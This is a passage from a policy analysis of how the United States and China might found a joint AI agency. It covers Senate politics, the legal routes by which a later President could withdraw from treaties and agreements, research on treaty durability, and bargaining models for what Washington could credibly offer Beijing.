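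Signing the letter was also easier than voting for a treaty would be, because the letter asked Trump to negotiate without committing anyone to accept the result. Democrats have repeatedly criticized his dealings with Xi. After the May summit, the Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, agreed that dialogue with China was important but accused Trump of achieving nothing for Americans. In September Schumer said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". If Trump negotiated an agreement on AI, some Democrats who like the idea might find reasons to object to the text.

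### Republican support

No Republican signed the Van Hollen letter, and a treaty could not pass without the votes of at least 11 Republicans. Among Republicans, James Lankford of Oklahoma expressed the clearest sympathy. He told Semafor in May that the two countries needed to talk about AI "just so there is some kind of international agreement", and said that AI threatened China's culture as well as America's. He was supporting Trump's plan for a dialogue, and it is unclear whether he would support anything binding.

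Banks's test leaves room for narrow talks. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who backed the tough resolution of May 2026, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in September about the threat of AI-enabled attacks. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Young wanted the National Security Council to hold formal discussions with developers. His request concerned American companies, not China, but a senator who worries about AI attacks on hospitals and power grids might listen to an argument for a joint incident center.

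A few conservatives outside Congress want much more. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement with Xi and end a competition that made humans more likely to lose control of AI. The article appealed to Trump's reputation as a dealmaker, which is probably how supporters would have to present an agreement to Republicans in Congress.

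### Public opinion

Voters seem less opposed to cooperation with China than Congress is. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about 2,100 adults how the United States should deal with China's growing power. Fifty-three percent chose "friendly cooperation and engagement" over working to limit that power, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Democrats and independents accounted for most of the support, so few Republican senators are likely to find the result reassuring.

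Most Americans also want rules for AI. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9 percent preferred speed.

Neither survey included a question about an AI agency with China, and both took place before most of the AI advances and incidents of 2026. Respondents who want safety rules may expect the United States to write them alone. Opponents of a treaty would also ask a different question, such as whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centers, and would probably get a very different answer.

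### The Senate from January 2027

The Democratic majority will change who chairs the committees that would handle an agency. The party normally gives each chair to its most senior member on the committee, so two signers of the Van Hollen letter are next in line to chair important committees.

Warren would replace Tim Scott as chair of the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. She could be receptive to an AI agreement, but she would resist any attempt by Trump to offer China chips in exchange for one. Cantwell would replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would probably handle much of the legislation needed to make American developers obey a limit. She put together a bipartisan package of AI bills when she last chaired the committee, in 2024, and in 2025 she helped stop a plan to block state AI laws for ten years.

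The Foreign Relations Committee, where a treaty would start, is harder to predict. Its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, is retiring, and Chris Coons of Delaware is next in seniority. He has worked with Republicans to restrict China for much of the past two years. In November 2025 he and Cotton introduced a resolution to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). He and Ricketts led the resolution of May 2026, but that month he also joined the statement calling dialogue with Beijing important.

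A chairman like Coons might help supporters of an agency. His record would make it hard for Republicans to accuse him of being soft on China, and he already works with some of the senators whose votes a treaty would need. But he would probably want the text to include verification and protection for American technology before he scheduled a vote. Trump would have to send him an agreement first, and the chip bills will almost certainly reach the Senate floor before any agreement does.

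## How a later President can withdraw

President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even if he founded an AI agency with China and won every vote on it in Congress, his successor could very probably withdraw the United States without asking Congress. The legal form of the original commitment would mainly affect how much notice the United States had to give and which American laws remained in force after it left.

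### Notice to the other government

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the main international rules for leaving an agreement. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law that binds all states. Under the convention, a government may leave by following the agreement's own exit clause. The Congressional Research Service notes that written notice from the head of state, head of government or foreign minister is enough. China could accept such a notice without asking whether Congress had agreed.

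If an agreement has no exit clause, a government may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the agreement implies it, and it must give 12 months' notice. Negotiators usually avoid this uncertainty by including an exit clause. The Open Skies Treaty requires six months' notice, and the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, requires a year. A country that leaves still owes whatever it committed to pay while it was a member, as News18's *Withdrawal Under Treaty Law* explains in the case of the International Solar Alliance.

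A nonbinding commitment requires no notice. A President could end the Super Intelligence Dialogue by never scheduling another round.

| Form of promise | Notice to China | Who can end it in Washington | What remains in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | As the exit clause requires | In practice the President, though Congress may be able to forbid it | Implementing legislation, until Congress repeals it |
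| Congressional-executive agreement | As the exit clause requires | Probably the President, unless Congress has forbidden it | The statute that approved the agreement, with any rules for companies |
| Sole executive agreement | As the exit clause requires | The President | Usually only executive orders, which the President can revoke |
| Nonbinding commitment | None | The President or a subordinate official | Usually nothing |

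If the United States left an agency it had founded with China, the founding agreement would end unless the two countries had already admitted other members.

### Who decides in Washington

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In 1798 Congress declared four treaties with France void. For the next hundred years, Congress or the Senate usually authorized the President to give notice of withdrawal, or approved it afterwards. William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899 without such approval, and over the 20th century it became normal for Presidents to act alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

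The leading court case on treaty withdrawal arose when President Jimmy Carter recognized the People's Republic of China and gave notice that he would end the 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress had passed a law asking him to consult it first, but the law did not forbid him to act. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court ruled for Carter.

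In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it raised a political question that judges should leave to Congress and the President. Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter, so the branches were not yet in real conflict. If it had, Powell wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. The defense treaty ended in January 1980.

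Later judges have mostly followed the four justices. When George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, 31 members of Congress sued, and a court dismissed the suit.

Under section 313 of the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of foreign relations law, the *Restatement (Fourth)*, the President may withdraw from a treaty if international law allows it. The Institute's commentary leaves room for Congress or the Senate to restrict this power. Most scholars agree with this position, but Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, would give Congress a larger role. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe his "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement takes the same degree of approval as joining it did. No court has adopted the rule.

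The Justice Department has moved in the other direction. When Trump was considering leaving NAFTA, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2018) concluded that he could do so alone because Congress had approved the agreement without limiting its exit clause. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding. The office did not say what would happen if Congress had forbidden withdrawal, but it answered that question two years later in a dispute about surveillance flights.

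Congress can also end an agreement against the President's wishes. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that required the government to end a tax treaty with South Africa. A 1951 law required Harry Truman to withdraw trade concessions from the Soviet Union and other countries under communist control. Congress could pass a similar law to leave an AI agency, although it would need two-thirds of each house if the President vetoed it.

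### Open Skies and the 120-day rule

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. In December 2019 Congress required the administration to tell it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) recounts how Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American exit in May 2020 without following that rule. The administration told Congress on May 22, the same day it gave notice to the treaty's other members.

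Four months later, the Justice Department defended this in an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It held that even a waiting period "unconstitutionally interferes" with the President's exclusive power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. This appears to be the first time the executive branch publicly claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all.

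Skipping the 120-day wait probably decided the outcome. If the administration had told Congress in May and waited, it could have given notice to the other members in mid-September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. By then Joe Biden, who opposed leaving, would have been President for two months and could have canceled the notice. Instead the United States left on November 22, 2020. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) suggested that the incoming Congress could pass a resolution affirming American membership, but Congress took no formal action. Biden decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left that December.

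### The NATO statute

In December 2023 Congress passed what appears to be the first law forbidding a President to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. Section 1250A of the annual defense act, based on a proposal by Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, applies only to the North Atlantic Treaty. The President may not suspend or end American membership unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act. The law also bars spending money on an unauthorized withdrawal and requires the President to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before suspending or ending membership.

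It is doubtful whether this restriction binds a President determined to leave. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* points out that it would be unconstitutional under the reasoning in the Open Skies opinion, which the Justice Department had not withdrawn by February 2026. Rubio, who proposed the restriction, is now Secretary of State and could be asked to send the withdrawal notice it forbids.

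Opponents of a withdrawal would first have to persuade a court to hear them. The argument that withdrawal is a political question, which courts should not decide, is weaker than it was in 1979 because a statute now exists. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges could decide a dispute between the President and Congress over the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because it concerned whether a law was constitutional. Finding someone entitled to sue would be harder. Courts usually reject suits by individual members of Congress because they share their injury with the whole institution. An early Senate version of the NATO law would have let either house authorize a suit, but negotiators dropped that provision.

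If a court did reach the main question, it would probably apply Justice Jackson's 1952 test, under which a President who defies Congress must show that the power belongs to him alone. When the passport case returned to the Supreme Court in 2015, the President won because only he can recognize foreign governments. A later President's lawyers would argue that withdrawing from a treaty also requires the country to speak with one voice, and that a President can fire officials even though the Senate approved their appointments. Their opponents would reply that the Constitution gives the Senate a share in making treaties but no comparable role in recognizing governments. The opponents' argument seems stronger, but as of February 2026 no court had ruled on a law of this kind.

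Congress could put a similar restriction in a statute approving an AI agency. The restriction might have a stronger constitutional basis than the NATO law, because the agency would affect American companies and Congress has express power over foreign commerce. The law that approved the World Trade Organization is a partial model. Under that law, Congress's approval ends "if, and only if" both houses pass a resolution that then becomes law, which arguably stops a President from withdrawing without Congress.

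But NATO has strong support in both parties. Members of Congress who distrust Beijing would be more likely to demand an easy exit from an AI agency than to forbid withdrawal.

### Paris and the World Health Organization

Recent Presidents have left agreements of every legal form.

| Agreement | How the United States approved it | Notice or announcement of exit | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
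| Missile defense treaty | Senate | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal | President alone, nonbinding | May 2018 | May 2018 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Senate | February 2019 | August 2019 |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | President alone | November 2019 | November 2020 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Senate | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| World Health Organization, first attempt | Act of Congress | July 2020 | Biden canceled it in January 2021 |
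| World Health Organization, second attempt | Act of Congress | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | President alone | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Senate | February 2026 | Due in February 2027 |

The Paris Agreement on climate change is the clearest case of the US position reversing with each change of party. The United States signed it in April 2016, and that September President Obama and Xi Jinping formally joined it together in Hangzhou. Obama did not send it to the Senate, relying instead on his own powers and on the earlier UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

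Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement's exit clause bars notice for the first three years, so he could not give it until November 2019, and the clause then requires a further year's wait. The exit took effect on November 4, 2020, one day after the election he lost, as the 21st Century Chronicle reports. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was back on February 19, 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline. Trump gave notice again a week into his second term. The three-year bar had passed, so this exit took only a year, until January 27, 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

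An AI charter could copy the Paris Agreement's rule that a country must wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal and another year before leaving. If the charter took effect in January 2028, neither country could give notice until January 2031 or leave until January 2032, a year before the next presidential term ends. The rule would keep the United States formally in the agency for most of that term, but it would not make the President cooperate. In 2017 Trump stopped carrying out the Paris Agreement on the day he announced the exit, more than three years before the exit took effect.

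When Congress approved membership in the World Health Organization in 1948, it required the country to give a year's notice before leaving and to pay its dues in full for the organization's current financial year. Trump first gave notice in July 2020, but Biden canceled it before the year was up. Trump restarted the withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and the United States left in January 2026 with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid. As in the Open Skies case, Congress had set terms for leaving but could not make the President follow them.

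### The letter to Iran

In March 2015, while Obama's diplomats were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, 47 Republican senators sent an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton organized it, and Rubio signed it. The senators warned that if Congress had not approved a deal, the next President could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", and future Congresses could change its terms.

The two countries and five other powers completed the deal that July as a nonbinding commitment. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the United States stopped applying many of its sanctions. Congress had not repealed the main sanctions laws, so Obama did this largely by waiving them for months at a time. On May 8, 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He did not have to give notice or win a vote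 in Congress. The sanctions returned in two stages over the next six months. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and Biden failed to revive the deal.

The senators had correctly predicted what the next President would do. An AI agency would be vulnerable in the same way if American cooperation depended on permissions that officials could withdraw. For example, if the Commerce Department wrote an exception to its export rules to let the agency's staff see data about chips, a later administration could remove the exception without leaving the agency.

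The letter also implied that approval by Congress would have made the deal much safer. Trump's later withdrawals give reason to doubt this.

### Sixty-six bodies in one memorandum

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies at once. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the United Nations and 31 connected with it. The 35 include the International Solar Alliance and a Washington-based committee of cotton-producing and cotton-trading countries.

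Jean Galbraith pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 are neither treaties nor organizations in the legal sense. Some are informal forums, and many are offices inside the United Nations that have no separate membership to give up. For the UN bodies, the memorandum therefore defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The United States can skip their meetings and stop voluntary contributions, but it still owes regular dues to the United Nations as a whole. Galbraith argues that it may not withhold the share that goes to offices it dislikes.

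The most important entry on the list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate approved it without opposition in 1992, and the United States became the first industrialized country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The United States is now the first country to leave the convention. It gave formal notice on February 27, 2026, and the exit takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Congress has not voted on the withdrawal, and Nevitt and Patel expect the courts not to intervene.

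### Staying in but not taking part

A President can also disable an organization without leaving it. The first Trump administration blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which it could do because appointments needed every member's consent. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear cases, and the Biden administration continued to block appointments. The United States remained a member throughout, so the withdrawal clause in the 1994 law never applied.

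An agency with two members would be even easier to disable. If the American seat were empty, an agency that needed both votes to set limits could not adopt or change one. An inspecting agency could do little if the United States stopped paying its half of the budget or rejected every inspector. The United States could undermine an advisory agency by giving it nothing useful.

A law like the NATO statute restricts only formal withdrawal, so it would not prevent a President from staying in the agency but refusing to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if a court stopped a President from leaving NATO, it might be unable to make him defend an ally. A court would find it similarly hard to make a President share information with Chinese officials or vote for a limit on training.

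### What leaving would not undo

When the United States leaves an agreement, the statutes that Congress passed to carry it out usually remain in force, because only another act of Congress can repeal them. Congress can also replace part of what the President gave up. After Carter ended the treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which commits the United States to make defensive weapons available to the island.

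A statute that limited training runs could therefore still bind OpenAI and Anthropic after the United States left the agency, while Chinese developers faced no such limit. Members of Congress would probably foresee this and make the limit lapse if either country withdrew. If they did not, a hostile President could order the Commerce Department to stop enforcing it and begin repealing the regulations. A later administration might enforce the statute again, so cautious companies might stay under the limit for a while.

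A rule that passed Senator Banks's test, such as a duty to report serious incidents, would be more likely to last. An American office could keep collecting the reports after the agency closed. A sole executive agreement or a nonbinding charter would leave no comparable law in place, because Congress would not have passed one.

### Coming back

The climate agreements show how quickly the United States can rejoin a large organization. A country joins the UN climate convention 90 days after depositing its papers, and the Paris Agreement after 30 days. Nevitt and Patel calculate that a new President could return the United States to both within 120 days of taking office in 2029.

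It is less clear whether the Senate would have to vote again. Galbraith has proposed three ways to rejoin the convention. A President could ask the Senate for consent again, join through another domestic procedure that needs no new vote, or rely on the Senate's 1992 resolution, which has not been cancelled. Nevitt and Patel think the third is the most likely and the best supported in law, because nothing in the resolution limits it to a single period of membership. No President has tried it, and Congress could prevent it by passing a law to cancel the resolution.

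These routes work because almost every other country still belongs to the climate convention. The United States has a much worse record of rejoining agreements with rivals. It has not returned to the missile defense treaty, the intermediate-range missile treaty, the Open Skies Treaty or the Iran deal. If an American exit ended the charter of a two-member agency, a later President would have no organization to rejoin and would have to negotiate a new one with Beijing. The founders could reduce this risk by admitting other members early, or by adopting a rule that if one founder leaves, the agency is suspended for a few years instead of closed.

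### Whether treaties last longer

The largest study of this question supports the Senate's procedure. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Julian Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as ended when the State Department dropped it from its regularly published list of agreements in force, using a companion guide that shows which ones have been removed. He identified treaties by the document number each receives on submission to the Senate. The data contain 129,518 observations, one for each year an agreement remained in force and one for the year it ended.

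Nyarko analyzed them with a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. The main model estimates the risk that an agreement still in force will end at a given age:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × e<sup>*xβ*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the baseline risk that an agreement ends at age *t*, *x* stands for the agreement's characteristics, and *β* measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers that risk. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for other characteristics that might affect how long an agreement lasts. Nyarko compares the treaty to a "pinky promise", because a President who goes to the trouble of a Senate vote shows other governments that the commitment is serious.

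The study cannot show that a Senate vote would make a particular agreement last, because Presidents choose which agreements to submit and may submit the ones they already expect to last. The statistical controls can remove only part of the effect of that choice. If Trump sent an AI charter to the Senate because Democrats insisted on it, the vote would be little evidence of his own commitment and no evidence of his successor's.

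The study also measures durability indirectly, by whether an agreement remains on the State Department's list, as Koremenos (2019) notes in a reply. An agreement can stay on the list for years after a government has stopped taking it seriously, and it can leave the list because it expired or finished its work. Nyarko's data also group together all binding agreements that did not go to the Senate as treaties, so they are a poor guide to how an agency approved by both houses would compare with one that a President joined alone. The study does not cover nonbinding commitments such as the Iran deal, or any agreements from Trump's two terms.

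### Whether a treaty would protect the agency

A treaty would give an AI agency almost no extra legal protection from the next President. The Senate approved the missile defense treaty, the intermediate-range missile treaty and the climate convention with little or no opposition, and in each case a later President alone decided to leave. A statute that expressly forbade withdrawal would probably protect the agency better in law than a treaty without such a restriction, although the Justice Department would dispute this.

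The political case for a treaty is better. The two missile treaties lasted about 30 and 31 years, and the first, on missile defense, stayed in force under every President from Nixon to Clinton. Republican senators who had voted for a treaty with China would have some reason to defend it against a Republican successor to Trump. Their support would weaken as they retired, and it could weaken much sooner if relations with Beijing got worse, because a President could then present leaving the agency as toughness. George W. Bush met only scattered objections in Congress when he left the missile defense treaty.

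How much the United States would lose by leaving would also depend on what the agency had achieved. If inspectors were giving Washington reliable information about Chinese data centers that American intelligence could not get elsewhere, a President who left would lose it, whether the Senate alone, both houses or neither house had approved the charter. An advisory agency would be much easier to give up. An agency that set limits might provide the most valuable information, but it would also give a President who believed the United States was ahead the strongest reason to leave.

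## What Washington could credibly offer Beijing

Chinese negotiators would know that Congress might reject an AI agreement and that the next President could withdraw from it. A difficult Congress can help an American negotiator win concessions, but the risk of withdrawal mostly makes an American promise worth less.

### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a President bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home whose approval he needs. A side's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is all the agreements that its legislators or other backers would approve. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

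Suppose the two governments are deciding how often inspectors may visit each large data center, and Washington wants more visits than Beijing does. If Congress would approve four or more visits a year and Beijing would accept up to twelve, they can settle on any number from four to twelve. If the agreement needs 67 Senate votes and the last few senators needed insist on at least eight visits, the range narrows to between eight and twelve, which suits Washington. If those senators insist on at least fourteen, no agreement is possible because Beijing would accept no more than twelve.

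A negotiator can use a difficult legislature as leverage, as Schelling argued, and the Carter administration tried this with Panama. According to Putnam, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The Senate approved the two treaties in 1978 with one vote more than required.

Later models partly support Schelling. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a tightly constrained negotiator gets a better deal from one who faces weaker constraints, though the opposite can happen when the negotiators lack full information. Washington may be the more constrained side, since diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that opinion at home forbids a deal. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, also found that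 constraints help a nationally elected president.

The need for Senate approval would probably give American negotiators less leverage over AI than it did over Panama, because most of the duties would be mutual. A concession from Panama generally made the canal treaties easier to pass. If Beijing accepted twelve inspections a year, it would expect the United States to accept twelve too, and senators who wanted inspectors in China might vote against the agreement to keep them out of American data centers.

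Putnam's basic model also assumes a negotiator with no preferences of his own, which does not describe Trump. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump could therefore reject an agreement that both Congress and Beijing would accept.

Including trade in the deal could make approval easier. Putnam describes how an international deal can change domestic groups' votes by offering them something they could not get at home. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and a package that included Chinese purchases of soybeans might win over some Republican senators from farm states. Opponents would say that Trump had traded access to American data centers for soybeans.

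### What a doubtful promise is worth

Putnam uses "involuntary defection" to describe a government breaking its word because it could not win approval at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing imports that raised tariffs on some chemicals, but Congress did not approve the change. Putnam thinks the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties gives American negotiators more leverage but also makes other governments "warier about dealing with the Americans".

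The chance that a later President withdraws lowers the value of the offer further. A simple formula shows how the two risks combine:

Value to China = *p* × (*B*<sub>1</sub> + *q* × *B*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *p* is the chance that Congress approves the agreement, *B*<sub>1</sub> is what China gains before Trump leaves office, *q* is the chance that the next President stays in, and *B*<sub>2</sub> is what China gains after that. Requiring a vote that is harder to win might raise *q*, as Nyarko's study of how long treaties last suggests, but it lowers *p*. With invented numbers, a treaty with a 30 percent chance of approval and a 60 percent chance of surviving the next President has an 18 percent chance of lasting, while a statute with chances of 50 and 40 percent has a 20 percent chance.

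Beijing would respond by offering less or asking for more at the start. Putnam adds that a government has reason to exaggerate its doubts, because this may get it a better offer.

Governments sometimes make a deal even when they doubt that the other side will keep it. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level. The agreement had no safeguard in case one side failed to act. The Germans and Japanese did their part more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, but he still kept his word, partly because breaking it would have done him too much harm. The President who takes office in 2029 may have less reason to keep a promise to Beijing, because a predecessor will have made it and the new President may have campaigned against it.

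### Chinese views of American promises

Chinese officials have complained for years that Washington quits agreements. In June 2020, after Trump announced a break with the World Health Organization, Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the United States was addicted to quitting. Officials do not seem to have made the same complaint about the AI dialogue, perhaps because they want it to continue.

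Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants at an AI governance center in Shanghai and published after the May summit, says the two governments began an AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024. They never scheduled the second round after Trump returned to office, which left the dialogue "effectively at a standstill". Beijing has therefore already seen one AI channel with Washington stall after a change of President. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) also notes, from the American side, that the leadership of US agencies turns over every four years.

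The Fudan researchers considered chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity about AI, and they found the American signals inconsistent. Trump first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" in Beijing, then said that they had. The Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips per company, but none had arrived by late May. The researchers blamed American licensing conditions and security reviews for much of the uncertainty, and predicted that China would not rely on foreign supplies it considered unstable for critical computing.

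*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead attributes the missing deliveries to Chinese restrictions on purchases. Both explanations may be partly true. The three junior researchers' article is also weak evidence of what China's leaders think. But a ban on Blackwell sales, which Congress is about to vote on, would support the researchers' view that Beijing cannot rely on American permission to buy chips.

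### Each agency by each legal route

The table assumes that all members of Congress vote, and that a statute approving an agency also contains the rules the agency needs.

| Route | Votes needed | Still missing for an advisory agency | Still missing for an inspecting agency | Still missing for a limit-setting agency | How a later President could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | Any US funding | Dues, and a law on warrants and trade secrets | The same, and a law that binds companies | Give notice and leave when the exit clause allows |
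| Statute | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate | Yearly funding | Yearly dues, and regulations | Yearly dues, and a regulation for each new limit | Give notice; the rules for companies stay until Congress repeals them |
| Sole executive agreement | None | US funding, and an answer to section 2672(a) | Dues, secure immunities and any right to enter private sites | Any legal limit on private developers | Give notice and revoke the executive orders |
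| Nonbinding commitment | None | US funding, and legal personality under international law | The same, and any right to enter private sites | Everything except limits on the government's own AI | Stop at once |

For an agency that inspects or sets limits, a statute needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty and does more. The main reasons to prefer a treaty are the political weight of a two-thirds vote and the risk that senators would treat limits on AI as arms control.

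### An inspecting agency signed in June 2027

Suppose Trump and Xi sign the charter of an inspecting agency on June 30, 2027, with an exit clause that requires a year's notice. Trump would then have almost 19 months left in office.

If the president sent the charter to the Senate as a treaty in September 2027, and senators took about seven months, as they did with New START, they would approve it in April 2028. Inspectors would still need a separate law before they could enter a private data center without the owner's consent. Congress passed the equivalent law for chemical plants 18 months after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. At that pace, it would pass this one in October 2029, nine months into the next presidency.

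The Senate might also put off the vote until after the election on November 7, 2028. Obama waited until after the 2010 midterms to hold the vote on New START, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support it, according to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019). But a treaty approved in December 2028 would leave nearly all the work to the next administration.

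A bill that approved the charter and set the rules for inspections could also pass by April 2028 if everything went well. The Commerce Department would then have to write regulations, which can take a year or more, so compulsory inspections might begin in the spring of 2029. Unlike a treaty, the bill would expire if Congress had not passed it by January 3, 2029.

A sole executive agreement could take effect on July 1, 2027. The agency could borrow staff from existing offices and soon send inspectors to government computing centers and any private ones whose owners agreed. The State Department would have to publish the text by the end of October. Opponents in Congress could use that autumn's spending bills to forbid any payment to the agency. From July 2028, they could also argue that American participation had exceeded the one-year limit in section 2672(a). A nonbinding charter would allow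 the same visits and avoid most of that dispute.

On January 20, 2029, a new President who disliked the agency could give notice of withdrawal under any of the three binding forms, and the United States would leave a year later. Under a nonbinding charter, the visits could stop on the President's first day. They might stop almost as quickly under a binding form, because the President could tell officials not to cooperate.

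By then, an agency founded without Congress could have carried out about 18 months of voluntary inspections, while one founded through a treaty or statute might not have carried out any compulsory ones. Beijing would be bargaining for compulsory inspections that only Trump's successor could deliver, so it would have good reason to wait for the election. The campaign could also make a deal harder to reach. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) uses a model to show that hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries when voters judge candidates by what they expect them to do next.

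### Starting small and adding law later

One way to use those 18 months is to start with a nonbinding agency and ask Congress to give it legal powers once it has produced results. World trade rules developed this way. After the International Trade Organization failed, governments kept working under a provisional agreement, the GATT, with a borrowed secretariat. Congress approved the GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 1994.

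That took more than four decades, and AI is developing much faster. The early, voluntary stage is also the easiest for a new President to end. To survive until 2030, an agency would need some support in law before January 2029. The easiest to get might be a line in a spending bill, which could provide money and immunities.

Asia Society expects channels between technical experts, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over one to two years, rather than a single treaty. It warns that support from the two leaders alone produces "a channel rather than a process". To last, the work would need agencies on both sides with the skill to test models and the authority to act on the results.

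### Bringing Congress in early

Congress could pass a fast-track law for AI agreements. Putnam explains that Congress created this procedure for trade agreements in 1974 partly to reassure other governments after the American Selling Price episode. The 1974 law also set up committees of industry representatives, which made interest groups face the consequences of their demands. A similar committee for AI could include developers, chipmakers and cloud companies.

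The fast-track law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and senators would have to vote before they had seen an agreement. Some might find this easier, because they could endorse goals such as protecting model weights without endorsing a deal with China. Others would see it as giving negotiators unlimited authority. Past trade laws gave Congress at most 90 days in session to vote, so the procedure would make the timing of the vote more predictable. The Commerce Department would still need time to write regulations.

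Consulting senators early needs no new law. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to see the West German chancellor. Byrd's visit helped persuade the Germans that Congress would not accept an immediate end to oil price controls but could accept one by 1981. In 1985 the Senate formed a bipartisan group to observe arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Three years later it easily approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

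Endorsements from senators who know the subject can also help a President whom critics consider too soft, as *The Ratification Premium* (2018) argues about arms control. Trump has a reputation for toughness, but members of both parties say he has given China too much on chips. He would therefore gain more support from the endorsement of a skeptic such as Jim Banks than from one by a senator who already wants an agreement. In return, Banks could demand changes that Beijing might refuse.

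### Promises that lapse

An agreement could release each country from its duties if the other stopped complying. This would help in Congress, because an American law could then stop binding OpenAI as soon as Chinese developers broke the limit. It would also protect Beijing from having to keep complying after the United States left.

Deciding when a country has stopped complying would be difficult, because in an agency with two members, the accused government could block a finding against itself. The Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem. Any one of the main participants could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Britain, France and Germany used the process in 2025. But if a clause is easy to trigger, a President who wants to leave the agency can also use it to do so quickly.

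The trigger should therefore be something both sides can see, such as a refused inspection or a missed report, and the first response could be a suspension of a few months. A hidden training run would not trigger anything until someone found it. The two countries could also match their inspections month by month, so that if either left, neither would have given up much more than it had received. This would make the bargain less dependent on trust, though it would work better for inspections than for a ceiling on training, where a few months of cheating could matter a great deal.

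### Dialogue without negotiation

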